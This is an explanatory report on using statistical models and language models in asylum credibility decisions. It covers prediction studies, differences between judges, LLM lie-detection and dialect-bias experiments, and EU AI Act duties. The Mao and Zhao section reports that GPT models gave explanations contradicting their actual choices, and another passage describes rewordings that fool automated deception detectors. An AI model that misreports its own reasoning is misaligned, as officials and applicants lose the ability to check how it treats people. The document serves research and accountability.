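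The researchers compared the models' answers with the two experts' labels for the 273 decisions, a dataset they call RAB-Cred. The experts' 98 per cent agreement on the 200 test decisions includes some luck, because two people who both use one label often will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert used each label. With *p*ₒ at 0.98 and *p*ₑ at about 0.37, kappa is 0.97. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

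The researchers tried 21 freely downloadable models with 30 versions of the instructions. Most models did better when the instructions explained what a credibility assessment is. The five best models, each with its three best versions of the instructions, then labelled the 200 test decisions. Their F1 scores ranged from 84.4 to 94.7 per cent. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of decisions deserving that label that the model finds:

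F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The researchers averaged F1 over the three labels, so that a rare label counted as much as a common one.

The majority vote of all 15 combinations of model and instructions was right about 192 of the 200 decisions (96 per cent). One of the experts reviewed the eight errors and considered four acceptable, two understandable and two unacceptable. More than half of the errors confused belief with disbelief. Every combination made at least one unacceptable mistake when used alone. Whenever fewer than three-quarters of the combinations were right about a decision, at least one expert had also been less than fully confident. A researcher could therefore have a person label the decisions on which the combinations disagree and use the models for the rest.

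A much simpler method, which assumes that the board disbelieved every applicant it refused and believed every applicant it accepted, scored only 53 per cent. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that in 41.5 per cent of cases, the board either made no credibility assessment or reached an outcome that contradicted it. However, their counts give 83 of 273 cases, or 30 per cent. They probably divided 83 by the 200 test decisions instead, which gives 41.5 per cent.

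Two of the decisions show that the outcome does not always depend on whether the board believed the applicant. The board believed a gay Coptic Christian from Egypt whose father had threatened to cut him into pieces, but refused him asylum because the majority thought he could live safely in Cairo. It disbelieved a 63-year-old Syrian woman's account of her family's political activities, but let her stay because she depended on her children in Denmark and had nobody in Syria.

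Even the correct labels record only what the board believed. If the board disbelieved a truthful applicant, the correct label is still "disbelieved", and a model that predicts it is scored as correct. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore state that nobody should use the labels to judge whether applicants are truthful or to automate decisions.

### Predicting American judges

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tried to predict outcomes using 602,500 records from US immigration courts, where judges had granted asylum in 35 per cent of cases. They trained a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their predictions. They tested it on the fifth of the records they had held back.

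| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict refusal) | 65% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the first court notice | 78% |
| Everything available when the case opened | 82% |

The last row adds features such as the applicant's language, the hearing location and whether the applicant had a lawyer. None of them describes the applicant's account of what happened. The program could predict about four outcomes in five before the judge had heard any testimony.

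Some of this predictability is legitimate. Nationality should matter because conditions differ between countries, but the judge's identity should not, at least where courts assign cases at random. Dunn and colleagues also found that the most predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearings before deciding, and suggest that they may be making snap or predetermined judgments. But a judge who refuses nearly everyone is predictable by definition, and court records omit much of what a judge hears.

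*Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (Chen and Eagel, 2017) used 492,903 hearings from 1981 to 2013. Chen and Eagel trained their program on earlier years and predicted the next, which is closer to how an authority would use such a tool. By 2013 its accuracy had reached 82 per cent. Always predicting refusal would have been right about 75 per cent of the time over the whole period, though the figure for 2013 alone may differ.

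The program relied most on trends in past decisions, such as the judge's average grant rate. However, Chen and Eagel had calculated some of these averages partly from later decisions, which nobody could have known at the time. When they removed them, accuracy averaged 79 per cent and the weights changed:

| Kind of information | Weight in the original program | Weight without later decisions |
|---|---|---|
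| Trends in past decisions | 49% | 27% |
| The case and applicant | 20% | 28% |
| The judge | 11% | 20% |
| News | 7% | 9% |
| The court | 7% | 9% |
| Weather | 2% | 3% |

The weights show how useful each factor was for prediction, not whether it caused the decisions. Even so, trends and the judge together still carried more weight than everything about the case. In the corrected version, the outcomes of the judge's previous five cases alone carried 9 per cent of the weight, almost as much as the applicant's nationality (10 per cent).

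More recent work on asylum decisions has found the same dependence on the judge. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a study in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that their models relied on the date of the hearing and, above all, on who the judge was. When the researchers kept only the decisions of six judges, three with very high grant rates and three with very low ones, accuracy rose. The choice of judges partly explains this, because the judge's name is nearly enough to predict the outcome when each judge almost always decides the same way. But the result shows that a model can become more accurate without getting better at assessing claims.

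### How much depends on the adjudicator

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, is the best-known study of differences between adjudicators. It covered 133,000 decisions by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges, and compared officials in the same building who dealt with applicants from the same country. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that publishes immigration court data, still found large gaps between judges in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025).

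| Adjudicators compared | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum officers in one office, Chinese applicants (2007 study) | 0% | 68% |
| Miami judges, Colombian applicants (2007 study) | 5% | 88% |
| San Francisco judges, all applicants (six years to August 2025) | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| New York judges, all applicants (six years to August 2025) | 2.6% | 92.4% |

Differences in grant rates between cities prove little about judges, because people from different countries settle in different places and some cities have more immigration lawyers. Comparing judges within one court is fairer. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that if a court assigns cases at random, judges who decide enough of them should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC includes only judges with at least 100 decisions, but warns that some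 judges have specialised caseloads.

These gaps are evidence of error even when the correct decisions are unknown. Let *q* be the share of applicants who should receive asylum. A judge who grants it to a share *g* must be wrong in at least |*g* − *q*| of cases. If two judges have equivalent caseloads, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their grant rates. The two San Francisco judges differ by 92 percentage points, so their error rates would average at least 46 per cent. The true minimum could be lower if they had different kinds of cases or served in different years. We also cannot tell from this calculation which judge is wrong more often, so a program trained on both judges' decisions cannot determine which judge to copy.

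The decisions also change over time. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges denied 94.1 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026, whereas they had granted more than half at one point in President Biden's term. By then, 279 judges had resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38 per cent of the number employed before that period. New appointments do not explain the whole change, because three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 also became stricter, with their denial rates rising by an average of 33 percentage points.

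Changes in policy and in the mix of cases may explain part of the difference between decisions in 2021 and 2026. But a program trained on decisions from 2021 would look inaccurate in 2026 even if applicants with the same claims gave the same testimony. A program that predicted refusal for everyone would have matched 94 per cent of the decisions in June 2026 while identifying no refugees.

### Whether a model could make decisions fairer

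Supporters of statistical tools see these gaps as the main reason to use them. A program gives the same answer to the same file at any time of day, whoever is on duty. The Verfassungsblog essay accepts that AI might reduce arbitrary differences by correcting for systematic errors and finding patterns that no single official could see. Combining judgments can also improve accuracy. In the Danish study, the models' combined vote was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for the best single model.

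Combining judgments removes only the mistakes that people make independently of one another. If most officials share a false belief about how truthful people behave, the combined judgment will reflect it. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants are all telling the truth, and 500 of them have PTSD. Past officials disbelieved 250 of those with PTSD and 100 of the others. A model that copies these decisions perfectly would also disbelieve half of the applicants with PTSD and a fifth of the others.

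| | With PTSD | Without PTSD | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Labelled not credible by officials and model | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Model's accuracy against past decisions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy against the truth | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The model's developers would report 100 per cent accuracy because it matched every past decision, including the 350 that wrongly disbelieved applicants. Another model that accepted every account would make no mistakes about these applicants but would score only 65 per cent against the past decisions, so anyone choosing by score would choose the first model.

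With the diagnosis removed from the data, the model could still learn to mark applicants down for missing dates, general answers or late disclosure, all of which are more common among people with PTSD. The Verfassungsblog essay calls this proxy discrimination, the use of an apparently neutral feature that is linked to a protected one.

A model can also extend a common error to every similar case. Suppose officials had disbelieved 260 of the 500 applicants with PTSD, and the model could distinguish applicants only by whether they had PTSD. If it applied officials' most common decision to everyone in each group, it would reject all 500 applicants with PTSD and accept everyone else. Wrongful disbelief would rise from 360 cases to 500, even though the model treated everyone within each group alike. If officials had instead disbelieved 240, the same method would accept everyone and eliminate wrongful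 disbelief. A small difference in past decisions can therefore determine whether consistency helps or harms truthful applicants.

Variation between officials also means that some applicants who are disbelieved at first instance are believed on appeal. If the first official and the appeal judge each have a one in two chance of disbelieving a truthful woman, and they judge independently, the chance that both disbelieve her is one in four. If both follow the same model and it labels her account not credible, both will disbelieve her. Real appeals are not fully independent, because the appeal judge usually reads the first decision, but a shared model would make them even less so.

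Officials could instead use statistics to examine their own habits. Dunn and colleagues suggest that judges could enter basic facts about a case into a program and see how it predicts they will rule, based on their past decisions. A judge who saw before the hearing that the program predicted a refusal might listen more carefully. Since 2006, TRAC has let American judges compare their denial rates with their colleagues'. It reports that the gaps temporarily narrowed when the courts made a concerted effort to reduce them.

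Feedback of this kind can turn into pressure to conform, even though an outlier may be the judge who is right most often. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues proposed better training and stronger, more independent appeals rather than quotas for grants. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), the law professor Stephen Legomsky feared that politicians would respond to inconsistency by firing adjudicators they considered outliers, and warned that this would severely compromise judges' independence. The recent departures of American judges make that concern more pressing, although TRAC's figures do not show whether grant rates affected who left.

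### A Canadian study of late claims

Models can also help researchers test the assumptions behind asylum policy. In March 2026 Canada closed its refugee tribunal to people who claim protection more than a year after first entering the country. They receive a risk assessment instead, usually on paper, with no guaranteed hearing and no appeal on the merits. The government defended the rule partly by arguing that genuine refugees claim promptly. Critics replied that people fleeing persecution over gender or sexual orientation often need longer. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) tested both positions on 28,852 published decisions from 2006 to 2025.

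Rehaag used a language model, Qwen3.5, to record whether each claim was late, whether it succeeded, and whether it involved gender, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. He chose a model that anyone can download so that other researchers could repeat the work. On a sample of 600 decisions, he compared its answers with those of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. The two models agreed on the outcome in almost every decision, on the grounds for the claim in 96 per cent, and on whether it was late in 91 per cent. Qwen3.5 found only 37 of the 46 late claims that the stronger model identified, so the study probably undercounts late claims.

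Rehaag then read 100 other decisions in full and judged 292 of the model's 293 labels defensible. The test was lenient because any reasonable reading passed, and Rehaag, the only reviewer, knew the expected results. Because the sample contained just eight late claims, Rehaag checked 25 more. Across both samples, Rehaag judged 32 of 33 "late" labels reasonable.

The results partly support the government. Among decisions with clear timing, 88 per cent of claimants had applied within a year. But about 42 per cent of late claims involved gender or sexual orientation, compared with 31 per cent of timely ones. The table shows how often claimants succeeded on review, which usually meant that the appeal tribunal or court set aside a refusal.

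| Type of claim | Tribunal appeal: late | Tribunal appeal: timely | Federal Court: late | Federal Court: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender or sexual orientation | 28% | 31% | 38% | 36% |
| Other grounds | 19% | 25% | 27% | 35% |

Late claims based on gender or sexual orientation did about as well as timely claims of the same kind, except at the appeal tribunal, where late claims based on sexual orientation succeeded less often than timely ones (27 per cent against 36). Late claims on other grounds did worse than timely ones, which fits the government's view that delay can indicate a weaker claim.

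A model that learned a single penalty for delay from all these decisions would therefore apply it to many claims where the record gives little support for such a penalty. The tribunal's guidelines warn adjudicators against that inference, because people may need time to disclose sexual violence or to accept their sexual orientation. Canadian officials may have wrongly held delay against such claimants, and reviewers may have corrected the mistakes. Rehaag notes that delay may instead reveal less about the merits of these claims, or that different kinds of refusal may reach review. The comparisons also do not control for country, year, legal representation or the individual adjudicator.

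The published decisions would make poor training data for a model meant to decide claims, because the model would learn that almost all claims fail. Claimants succeeded in only 4 per cent of the first-instance decisions that the tribunal itself published and that had clear timing and outcomes. The tribunal's overall acceptance rate has averaged 63 per cent over five years, according to figures Rehaag cites from the Canadian Council for Refugees. For much of the period, the tribunal usually gave written reasons only when it refused a claim.

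Rehaag could work around this by comparing groups within the same set of decisions, although the choice of which decisions to publish may still have affected the results. Nobody can yet use published decisions to compare how late claimants fare under the new procedure, because the Canadian government does not publish its risk assessments.

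## Experiments in which language models judge truthfulness and immigration cases

The Danish and Canadian studies applied models to decisions that officials had already written. Someone could also give a general-purpose language model an applicant's own account and ask whether it is true. No asylum authority is known to do this, though British inspectors found staff using ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Researchers have tested how language models detect everyday lies, choose between immigrants and respond to different ways of speaking, but apparently not how they judge the credibility of asylum accounts.

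### Models as lie detectors

In one recent test, language models judged truthfulness about as well as people. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 written statements, 416 true and 284 false. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group identifies as the model behind the British asylum tools. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews in which students denied cheating at a trivia game. The instructions summarised one of seven theories of deception and told the model to answer "truthful" or "deceptive".

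Across 39,200 judgments, the models accepted 61 per cent of the true statements and identified 45 per cent of the lies. The figures for people in Bond and DePaulo's review were 61 and 47 per cent. The models' overall accuracy was 54.6 per cent, lower than the 59.4 per cent that a program would have scored by calling every statement true.

The results varied greatly depending on which theory the instructions included. The last two columns of the table show what the same rates would produce for 1,000 claims, 200 of them fabricated.

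| Theory in the instructions | True statements accepted | Lies caught | Fabricated claims flagged | Truthful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory: most communication is honest | 88.7% | 12.8% | 26 | 90 |
| Leakage: hidden emotions show in behaviour | 57.6% | 46.9% | 94 | 339 |
| Details and complications: true accounts have more of both | 54.8% | 64.6% | 129 | 362 |
| Verifiability: honest people offer details that someone could check | 39.4% | 78.3% | 157 | 485 |

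The models flagged more than five times as many truthful people under the verifiability approach as under truth-default theory, but the flags were about equally unreliable. In every row, between 74 and 78 per cent of the flagged claims are truthful, compared with 80 per cent of all claims. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had little evidence, but no better information about who was lying. Levine developed truth-default theory, but took no part in building the system or calculating the results.

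The two theories about detail separated truths from lies slightly better than the others, mainly because they worked on hotel reviews. They failed on one set of interviews about cheating, with 94 honest students and 18 liars. When the models were given only the summary of the verifiability approach, they labelled 76 per cent of the honest denials and 75 per cent of the false ones deceptive. A student who did not cheat has few checkable facts to offer, and an asylum applicant who was held in an unrecorded prison could have the same problem.

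All the instructions in this experiment contained a theory, so the experiment does not show how the models respond to a neutral question. Other studies suggest that language models usually judge statements truthful. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested models on seven datasets and found this tendency when the instructions were simple. Asking for step-by-step reasoning pushed smaller models the other way, but larger ones still tended to judge statements truthful. According to Markowitz and Levine, an earlier study found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost everything truthful, even when the instructions encouraged suspicion.

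Whether a model tends to classify statements as true or false can depend on the material. In a 2025 experiment, the same two researchers found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classified most people's opinions about their friends as truthful, but classified most students in videos of cheating interrogations as lying. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. An asylum interview is more like an interrogation than a chat about friends, so a model might not give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

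The best result comes from a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, which Markowitz and Levine also describe. Models reached nearly 80 per cent accuracy on recordings from real trials, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. On the same collection of trials, the models in the 2026 experiment scored between 56 and 64 per cent under six of the seven theories. Miah and colleagues got better results when they showed models labelled examples, which may explain part of the gap. The models' training text may also have included reports of some of these public trials.

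Rewording a statement can change an automated detector's verdict. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people rewrote statements to fool such a detector, and about half of their attempts succeeded, both at making lies look true (52.7 per cent) and at making truths look false (52.2 per cent). The paper warns that retelling, translating or summarising a lie could also lead a model to judge it true. Most asylum accounts are recorded through an interpreter, so a model's verdict could depend partly on the interpreter's choice of words.

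### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as US immigration officers. Each model compared 10,000 pairs of invented applicants and chose the one in each pair who was "better for admission". The profiles gave each applicant's gender, education, English ability, country of origin, profession, work experience, job plans, reason for applying and earlier trips to the United States. Hainmueller and Hopkins had designed the task for people, so the models' choices could be compared directly with human ones.

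The researchers used a logit model, which gives each feature a weight *β*. If two applicants differ in only one feature, the model estimates that the one with that feature is chosen with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*))

A weight of 0 gives 50 per cent. The table converts some of the published weights into these probabilities.

| Applicant with the feature, and rival | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
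|---|---|---|---|
| Job contract, against someone who will look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Broken English, against fluent English | 42% | 9% | 13% |
| Interpreter, against fluent English | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Fleeing persecution, against joining family | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Man, against woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| German, against Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Sudanese, against Indian | 42% | 48% | 58% |
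| Iraqi, against Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The models mostly favoured the same kinds of applicants as people did, but more strongly. The penalty for broken English is the most worrying for asylum, because a refugee's English is unrelated to the danger they face at home. GPT-4 also rejected nearly everyone who had once entered the country without permission, as many refugees have to do.

Nationality had smaller and less predictable effects. People marked down applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. GPT-3.5 showed no significant bias against them, but it favoured Germans, French people and Poles over Indians. For GPT-4, five of the nine comparisons with India were significant, and it favoured Iraqis and Sudanese and marked down Mexicans. Mao and Zhao write that most countries made no significant difference to the models, which is true of GPT-3.5 but not of GPT-4.

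The models' explanations did not always match their choices, so an authority cannot find out how a model treats applicants by asking it. When interviewed, the models recommended "additional scrutiny and security checks" for applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, although GPT-4 had favoured applicants from two of these countries. GPT-3.5 answered that choosing by gender would be discrimination, but it would choose the woman in 58 per cent of otherwise equal pairs.

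The experiment has limited relevance to current systems because both models are old, and stronger ones may choose differently. It also has limited relevance to credibility, since the profiles contained no story to believe or doubt and asylum applicants do not compete for a place. However, GPT-3.5 did touch on credibility in one explanation, where it treated promptness as a sign of truth without being instructed to. It wrote that an applicant's many earlier visits "might raise questions about the sincerity of their asylum claim", because the person could have applied sooner.

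### Dialect and non-native writing

Researchers can give a model the same message in two dialects and compare its responses to test whether it judges people by how they speak. Hofmann and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2024. The models they tested associated African American English with more negative traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s, yet described African Americans fairly positively when the group was named. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the gap between responses to the dialect and to the named group was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

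Newer work has extended the method to dialects that asylum applicants might speak. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely ten freely downloadable models were to use a particular adjective after each sentence to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For a possible tenant, "corrupt" was 68 per cent more likely after Pidgin than after standard American English. For a possible neighbour, "shady" was 74 per cent more likely after African American English and "foreign" 135 per cent more likely after Pidgin.

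These are the most extreme adjectives, and the average effects were small, only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial facts such as whether a person likes red or blue. Pidgin also made some opposite adjectives more likely, including both "reliable" and "unreliable", which suggests that the shifts partly reflected confusion. The models associated fewer negative adjectives with standard Nigerian English than with standard American English. An interpreter who turns an applicant's Pidgin into formal English might therefore improve a model's assessment of the applicant without changing the facts.

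Bias can also affect models' choices. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, gave ten models passages by two writers with the same content, taken from Wikipedia, one in standard German and the other in a regional dialect such as Bavarian. In one task, the models matched the writers to jobs, and GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that required less education about 95 per cent of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Random spelling and word errors in standard German produced less bias than dialect did on most traits, so the models were not simply reacting to untidy text.

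The German results probably overstate what would happen in an asylum office. The models had to compare two writers, whereas an official considers one applicant at a time, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that such comparisons increase the bias. The German study tested whether models see dialect writers as uneducated or careless, but not whether they see them as dishonest.

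Language models can rate people lower for non-native writing even without comparing it directly with native writing. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) tested six models on emails by learners of Japanese and on versions rewritten by native speakers. The models rated the learners lower on competence and warmth, though they had no information about who the writers were. If an interpreter is not a native speaker of the official's language, a model might attribute the interpreter's mistakes to the applicant.

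However, a lower opinion of someone's language need not mean less trust. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), models played a game in which they had to identify who was deceiving them. They could tell which players had a restricted range of language but did not trust them less, with any difference within 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. This is the only one of these experiments that measured trust directly, though a game between AI players is very different from an asylum interview.

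The direction of language bias also depends on the task. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), models rated identical content about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian, French or Spanish. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when models choose between answers in different languages, most favour English regardless of which answer is correct. An authority that translated only some accounts into English could therefore introduce a bias without being able to predict which applicants would benefit.

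### The missing test on asylum accounts

No published experiment appears to have varied the consistency, amount of detail or signs of trauma in an asylum account and measured whether a language model judged it credible. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) come closest in *MIRAGE*. They wrote refugee case files that differed only in the applicant's religious identity and asked models to summarise each file for an official. Their table of results by model contains only placeholder numbers, so the paper does not yet show how models treat these claims. The design also tests for bias against a group, not how models use credibility cues.

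Other experiments cannot fill this gap. Recognising invented hotel reviews does not test whether a model can judge an account of torture from seven years earlier, told through an interpreter by someone with PTSD. Accuracy on one kind of lie is also little evidence of accuracy on another, since the details and complications theory worked on hotel reviews but failed on interviews about cheating. The dialect studies measure what a model associates with a speaker, but a model could associate a man with little education and still rate everything he says as true.

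### How a model could pick up human credibility cues

Language models learn from human writing, which includes the folk belief that liars are nervous, vague and hesitant. A model reading a transcript cannot observe the applicant's demeanour, but it can still pick up hesitant phrases such as "I think" or "maybe". *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites research in which models grading written answers gave lower marks for expressions of uncertainty. If this carries over to testimony, a woman who honestly says "March, or maybe April" would be judged less credible than one who picks a month.

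Models may also learn the opposite habit, a lean towards belief, from human writing. People tend to assume that others are honest, and *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* attributes the models' general lean towards belief to this. A model might accept most accounts but be less likely to believe applicants who hesitate or cannot remember. Its average rate of belief would then look high even if it often disbelieved traumatised people.

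*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) explains that multilingual models learn mostly from English and apply its associations to other languages. For example, a model may link "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove can be an insult. A model could likewise apply English-language ideas about how a truthful person talks to Amharic, which has very little training text.

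An authority could deliberately introduce human cues by putting its credibility guidance in the model's instructions. The experiment by Markowitz and Levine is the best available evidence of what might happen, though it used psychological theories instead of asylum guidance. A few sentences about verifiable detail made the models disbelieve most truthful people. Adding passages from the academic literature did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5 per cent with them and 54.6 per cent without. Whoever writes the instructions may therefore largely decide how many truthful applicants the model disbelieves, perhaps without realising it.

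*Grounded but Not Immune* also cites evidence that models tend to confirm hypotheses suggested by their instructions, so an official who asks for "the contradictions that undermine this claim" may get a more damaging answer than one who asks whether the two accounts agree.

Training a model on past decisions would pass on officials' mistakes, and including a few old decisions as examples in its instructions could do the same. Labelled examples helped in the study by Miah and colleagues, but those labels were correct.

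Human feedback can also introduce bias. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's preferences for African American English than for standard English, and often gave it lower scores. A reward model trained on officials' ratings of a language model's draft credibility assessments could similarly learn the officials' habits.

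### Telling a model to ignore weak cues

In principle, an authority could instruct a model not to count a changed date, a vague answer or late disclosure of rape against an applicant, and the instruction would apply to every case, whereas officials need training and may still rely on old habits when tired.

There is little evidence that such an instruction would work. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites studies in which appeals to authority raised the scores that models gave, even when the instructions warned against this. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) call instructions against bias "brittle", meaning that an instruction that works against one bias may fail against another. They also had a second model check the first one's reasoning. The best single checker raised the overall score only from 0.805 to 0.824, and some models that resisted a bias were poor at correcting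 it in other models.

Models may at least be able to recognise when a cue deserves less weight. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), GPT-5 estimated PTSD severity from interviews more accurately than human raters did. Such a model could warn an official that trauma might explain a gap in an account. But Haaze's results suggest that an estimate of severity would not show how much vagueness the official should excuse.

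Instructions can reduce wrongful disbelief. When given instructions based on truth-default theory, the models rejected only 11 per cent of true statements, but they also accepted 87 per cent of lies. The instructions made them more lenient towards everyone without making them better at ignoring misleading cues. An authority that considers wrongful disbelief much worse than wrongful belief might still prefer the lenient model.

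## What European Union law requires of AI in asylum cases

The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are the main laws governing software in European asylum procedures. The AI Act, adopted by the EU in 2024, sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The GDPR restricts automated decisions about people. Neither law bans all software that estimates whether an applicant is telling the truth, but in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out a psychological test that Hungary had used for a similar purpose.

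### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists four kinds of high-risk system in migration, asylum and border control:

- polygraphs and similar tools
- systems that assess whether a person who wants to enter or has entered a country poses a risk, for example to security
- systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence
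- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except by checking travel documents

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, give examples of each. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of how the Commission will apply the Act, and national regulators are likely to follow them.

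The AI Act permits high-risk systems if they meet its requirements. A lie detector such as iBorderCtrl would count as high-risk, and in the Commission's view it would not be illegal merely because it misread stress or cultural habits. A tool that ranked migrants over time by their general trustworthiness might be illegal, because the Act bans some forms of social scoring. The use of any high-risk system must also comply with asylum law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

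A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so an authority cannot change that classification simply by having an official make the final decision.

### Duties on developers and authorities

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and brings it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. An asylum authority that commissions its own software can be both.

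| Duty | Provider | Asylum authority as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible, and check for bias | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions for use | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits and disregard its output | Assign trained staff with the authority to do so |
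| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Fundamental rights assessment | None, but its information feeds into the assessment | Assess the risks before first use |

Providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance with the AI Act. The Commission expects an outside body to assess an asylum tool that also falls into one of the Act's biometric categories, such as emotion recognition.

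The Act's data rules partly address the problem of training on past decisions. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measures, so a provider that trained a model on refusals would have to say whether a refusal stands for a false account or only for an official's opinion. But the Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and nobody can count how often officials wrongly disbelieved applicants without knowing which accounts were true.

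Checking for bias often requires sensitive information. For example, a tester has to know who has PTSD to find out whether a tool makes more mistakes with traumatised people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, allows providers and deployers to use such data where strictly necessary and where artificial or anonymised data would not work. It does not require them to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

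Keeping logs for six months may not be enough in an asylum case, because an appeal can take longer. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping the logs until the last appeal is over. Otherwise a court might be unable to find out what the software showed the official.

The fundamental rights assessment must describe how the authority will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a page on the Commission's information site, the authority must report the results to the regulator. The article does not require the authority to measure how often the system misjudges truthful applicants or to publish the assessment.

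Authorities must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps decide their case. An applicant who receives a harmful decision based on a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The British Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses its summarising tool in their case.

### A register the public cannot see

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Entries for migration and asylum go into a closed section. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national regulators can read that section.

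Even these regulators see little information in the closed entries, which give the system's name, purpose and status. The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VIII* shows that, unlike the public entries, they omit the description of the system's data and operating logic and the summary of the fundamental rights assessment. If a provider has decided that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, the closed entry does not state the ground for the exemption.

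Publishing a tool's name and purpose would seldom help smugglers much, though secrecy may make it harder for them to learn how to evade it. The German government has already published far more than that about DIAS in its answers to parliament. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documents through the regulator. Applicants and their lawyers have no such access, so they depend on the authority to tell them that a system exists.

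### The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks

A provider may treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a finished decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not change a completed assessment without proper human review.
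- It performs a preparatory task, such as transcribing an interview.

None of the duties in the table above apply to an exempt system. A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health, behaviour or reliability.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must document their reasoning and show it to regulators on request. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Exempt systems must still be registered in the database. The Commission proposed removing this requirement, but the law firm Freshfields reports that negotiators dropped the proposal.

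An interview summariser may be exempt under the Commission's draft, which exempts tools that produce neutral summaries "without advising on next steps or suggesting outcomes". The argument for this exemption is that an official still has the transcript and makes the assessment, and the summary contains no view on credibility. The argument against it is that choosing what to include can affect the assessment as much as stating a view would. In the invented British example, omissions alone made a consistent account look contradictory.

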